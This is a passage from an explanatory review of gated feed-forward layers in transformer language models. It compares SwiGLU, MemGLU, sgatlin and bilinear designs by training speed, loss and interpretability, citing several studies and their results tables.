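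*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* argues instead that gating helps by making training faster. Its analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Training needs more steps as the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, grows. Gating multiplies each entry by the similarity of the two inputs, so different inputs interfere less and the condition number falls from the order of $n/d$ to $n/d^2$ for $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates.

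This proof covers networks with one hidden layer and random inputs, but replacing ungated layers with gated ones in GPT-2 also lowered the measured condition number. Gated and ungated models with the same training loss had nearly the same gap between training and held-out loss, which suggests that gating helps by speeding up training. The theory also predicts that ungated networks learn faster at first and gated ones overtake them later. That might explain the weaker storage of rare facts, although neither work tests the connection.

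### Does the gate have to stay open?

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether models need Swish's unlimited range. They replaced Swish with a gate that closes again at large readings, and called the result MemGLU:

$$f(g) = c\,\frac{\tanh(g)}{\cosh(g)}$$

With $c = 1$, the gate peaks at 0.5 when $g$ is about 0.88, then falls towards zero as $g$ increases. If the toy neuron's up reading is 3, its activation is 1.5 at the peak, 0.77 at $g = 2$ and 0.04 at $g = 5$. With the same up reading, the SwiGLU neuron's activation at $g = 5$ is 14.9.

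Ge and colleagues trained pairs of small language models that differed only in the gate function. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They chose $c$ so that the two gates' typical outputs were equally large at the start. Each comparison used three random seeds.

| Model size | SwiGLU loss | MemGLU loss | Difference | Pairs MemGLU won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
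| 9 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | −0.111% | 3 of 3 |
| 30 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | +0.122% | 0 of 3 |

We can learn little from the 9-million-parameter result, because a loss of 5.7 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.3%. The larger model is a better test, and there SwiGLU did better in every pair, but the probability it gave the correct token was only about 0.4% higher in relative terms.

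Ge and colleagues then limited large gate outputs in the finished SwiGLU models without any further training:

| Change to the gate's positive side | Added loss, 9 million | Added loss, 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cap it | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Weaken it gradually | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Remove it | 0.403 | 0.960 |

Even the cap lowers the larger model's probability on the correct token by about 11% of its original value, and removal lowers it by 62%. Dam and Gopalakrishnan saw the same pattern with the negative side of Swish. Trained models need it, but small models can learn to do without it. Small models seem to adapt to whatever gate they have, so a gate's importance in a trained model doesn't show that a model trained with a different gate would perform worse.

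The two designs reach similar losses in different ways. In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, 5.0% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for 54.9% of the total squared size of the activations. In the MemGLU models the figures were 4.0% and 8.6%. An account of SwiGLU neurons based on their rare, strong activations would therefore not apply to MemGLU.

Ge and colleagues make no claims about interpretability. Like a bilinear layer, MemGLU gives the same output for an input and its negative. But unlike in SwiGLU, a negative gate value lets through as much signal as a positive one of the same size, so none of the four combinations of gate and value signs is reliably weak.

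### A sparse layer without an activation function

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, changes the gate more radically, aiming for a layer that is both cheaper and easier to read. The layer, called sgatlin, has a very large pool of neurons and uses only a few on each token. A small gating network scores the neurons, keeps the highest-scoring ones and computes

$$\sum_{i\ \mathrm{selected}} g_i\,(w_u^{(i)}\cdot x)\,w_d^{(i)}$$

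where $g_i$ is the neuron's score. The pool is divided into 16 groups, with eight neurons selected from each. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, each layer has 92,416 neurons and uses 128 per token.

Scoring every neuron separately would be slow, so the network computes two lists of 76 scores for each group. Each of the group's 5,776 neurons corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, and its score is their sum.

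The layer's only nonlinear steps are selecting neurons and multiplying. Each score is a linear function of the input, so a selected neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, as a bilinear neuron does. For any fixed selection, an interaction tensor describes the whole layer.

Schug compared sgatlin with GELU, SwiGLU and two mixture-of-experts layers, giving every model the same budget of arithmetic operations. Schug reports better perplexity for sgatlin across budgets in the abstract, but only calls the results "competitive" in the main text. The training settings were tuned on a SwiGLU model, so they shouldn't favor sgatlin. However, sgatlin needs memory for far more weights per operation.

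Adding an activation function to the neurons raised perplexity from 18.19 to 20.64 with Swish and 21.09 with ReLU. The selection apparently gives the layer enough nonlinearity on its own.

The evidence on readability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug used the set of scores on each token to represent the computation there, then looked for tokens with similar scores. The nearest neighbors of the name "Max" were mostly other names, and those of "dog" included other animals, but those of "wore" had no clear relation to the word.

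Schug also swapped the scores between prompts such as "The turtle was" and the same sentence with another noun. This moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's adjective, with a larger effect at the noun than at the last word, so the scores carry some of the model's knowledge. But Schug didn't run these tests on a SwiGLU model, so they don't show that sgatlin is easier to interpret.

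### An unmeasured cost

Gating gives interpreters more sign cases to check and makes gradient methods count credit twice. In SwiGLU, the Swish function also prevents the layer from being written exactly as a tensor. These are arguments about method, and whether gated models are harder to understand in practice is a separate question.

Researchers could measure how gating affects interpretability by training gated and ungated models of equal size on the same data, then comparing automated neuron descriptions, how well single units detect concepts, and the quality of sparse autoencoders. No published study appears to have done this. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) doesn't test gating, but it uses three automated scores to compare neurons in a redesigned layer with those in GPT-2's MLP, and the comparison of neuron descriptions could use the same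 method.

The closest evidence comes from *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026), which fitted the best linear map to every MLP layer in three models, each with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The table shows how much of the layers' output variance the maps explained.

| Model | MLP type | Average over layers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GELU | 57% | 22% | 99.6% |
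| llama-160m | SwiGLU | 59% | 37% | 98% |
| Pythia-160m | GELU | 79% | 45% | 99% |

The gated model falls between the two ungated ones, so these differences probably come from training more than from the activation function. The models had different training data, however, and a layer that is close to linear isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

Whipp also added a small bilinear formula to each linear map, which typically explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, even in the gated model. The formula had only 16 product terms, whereas a layer of llama-160m has 3,072 neurons, so the result doesn't rule out that a full interaction tensor would fit well.

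A matched experiment would also need a definition of a unit. Shazeer's gated layers had a third fewer neurons than the ungated ones, but a third more units if we count each pole separately, so the result could depend on the definition. Cammarata's high estimate for the poles of a gated model isn't enough to compare gated and ungated models, because the less encouraging studies of older models also used weaker tools.

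### Would developers switch?

A bilinear layer is the easiest replacement for SwiGLU. It uses the same three matrices, runs on the same hardware and matches or nearly matches SwiGLU's loss in most tests. But those tests stop at about 500 million parameters, and developers would be taking a risk for analysis methods that nobody has yet shown to work on a large model.

Tarasov and colleagues point out that any structured replacement for an MLP layer must compete with large matrix multiplications, which GPUs are highly optimized to run. MemGLU lowered training speed by 10.5% and raised peak memory use by 18.8% at 30 million parameters, partly because it lacked optimized code. Schug's comparison counts operations rather than training time, so it leaves out the advantage that dense layers have on current hardware.

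Designs built for readability also tend to be only partly readable. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built hidden units that compute "A and B" or "A but not B" from two sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. A 125-million-parameter language model with these units matched the perplexity of a GELU model of the same size but did slightly worse on grammar.

Oskin fixed much of the grammar problem by adding units with a short memory of earlier tokens. Some of these units were readable, such as one kind that responds to a comparative and predicts "than". But only a few percent of the network was readable in this way, and training failed when every hidden unit was logical.

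Schug notes that earlier layers designed for interpretability usually lost performance or didn't scale, which limited their adoption. Developers have a stronger reason to try sgatlin, because it might also make models cheaper to train. That depends on whether its reduced arithmetic also saves time on real hardware, which Schug hasn't tested.
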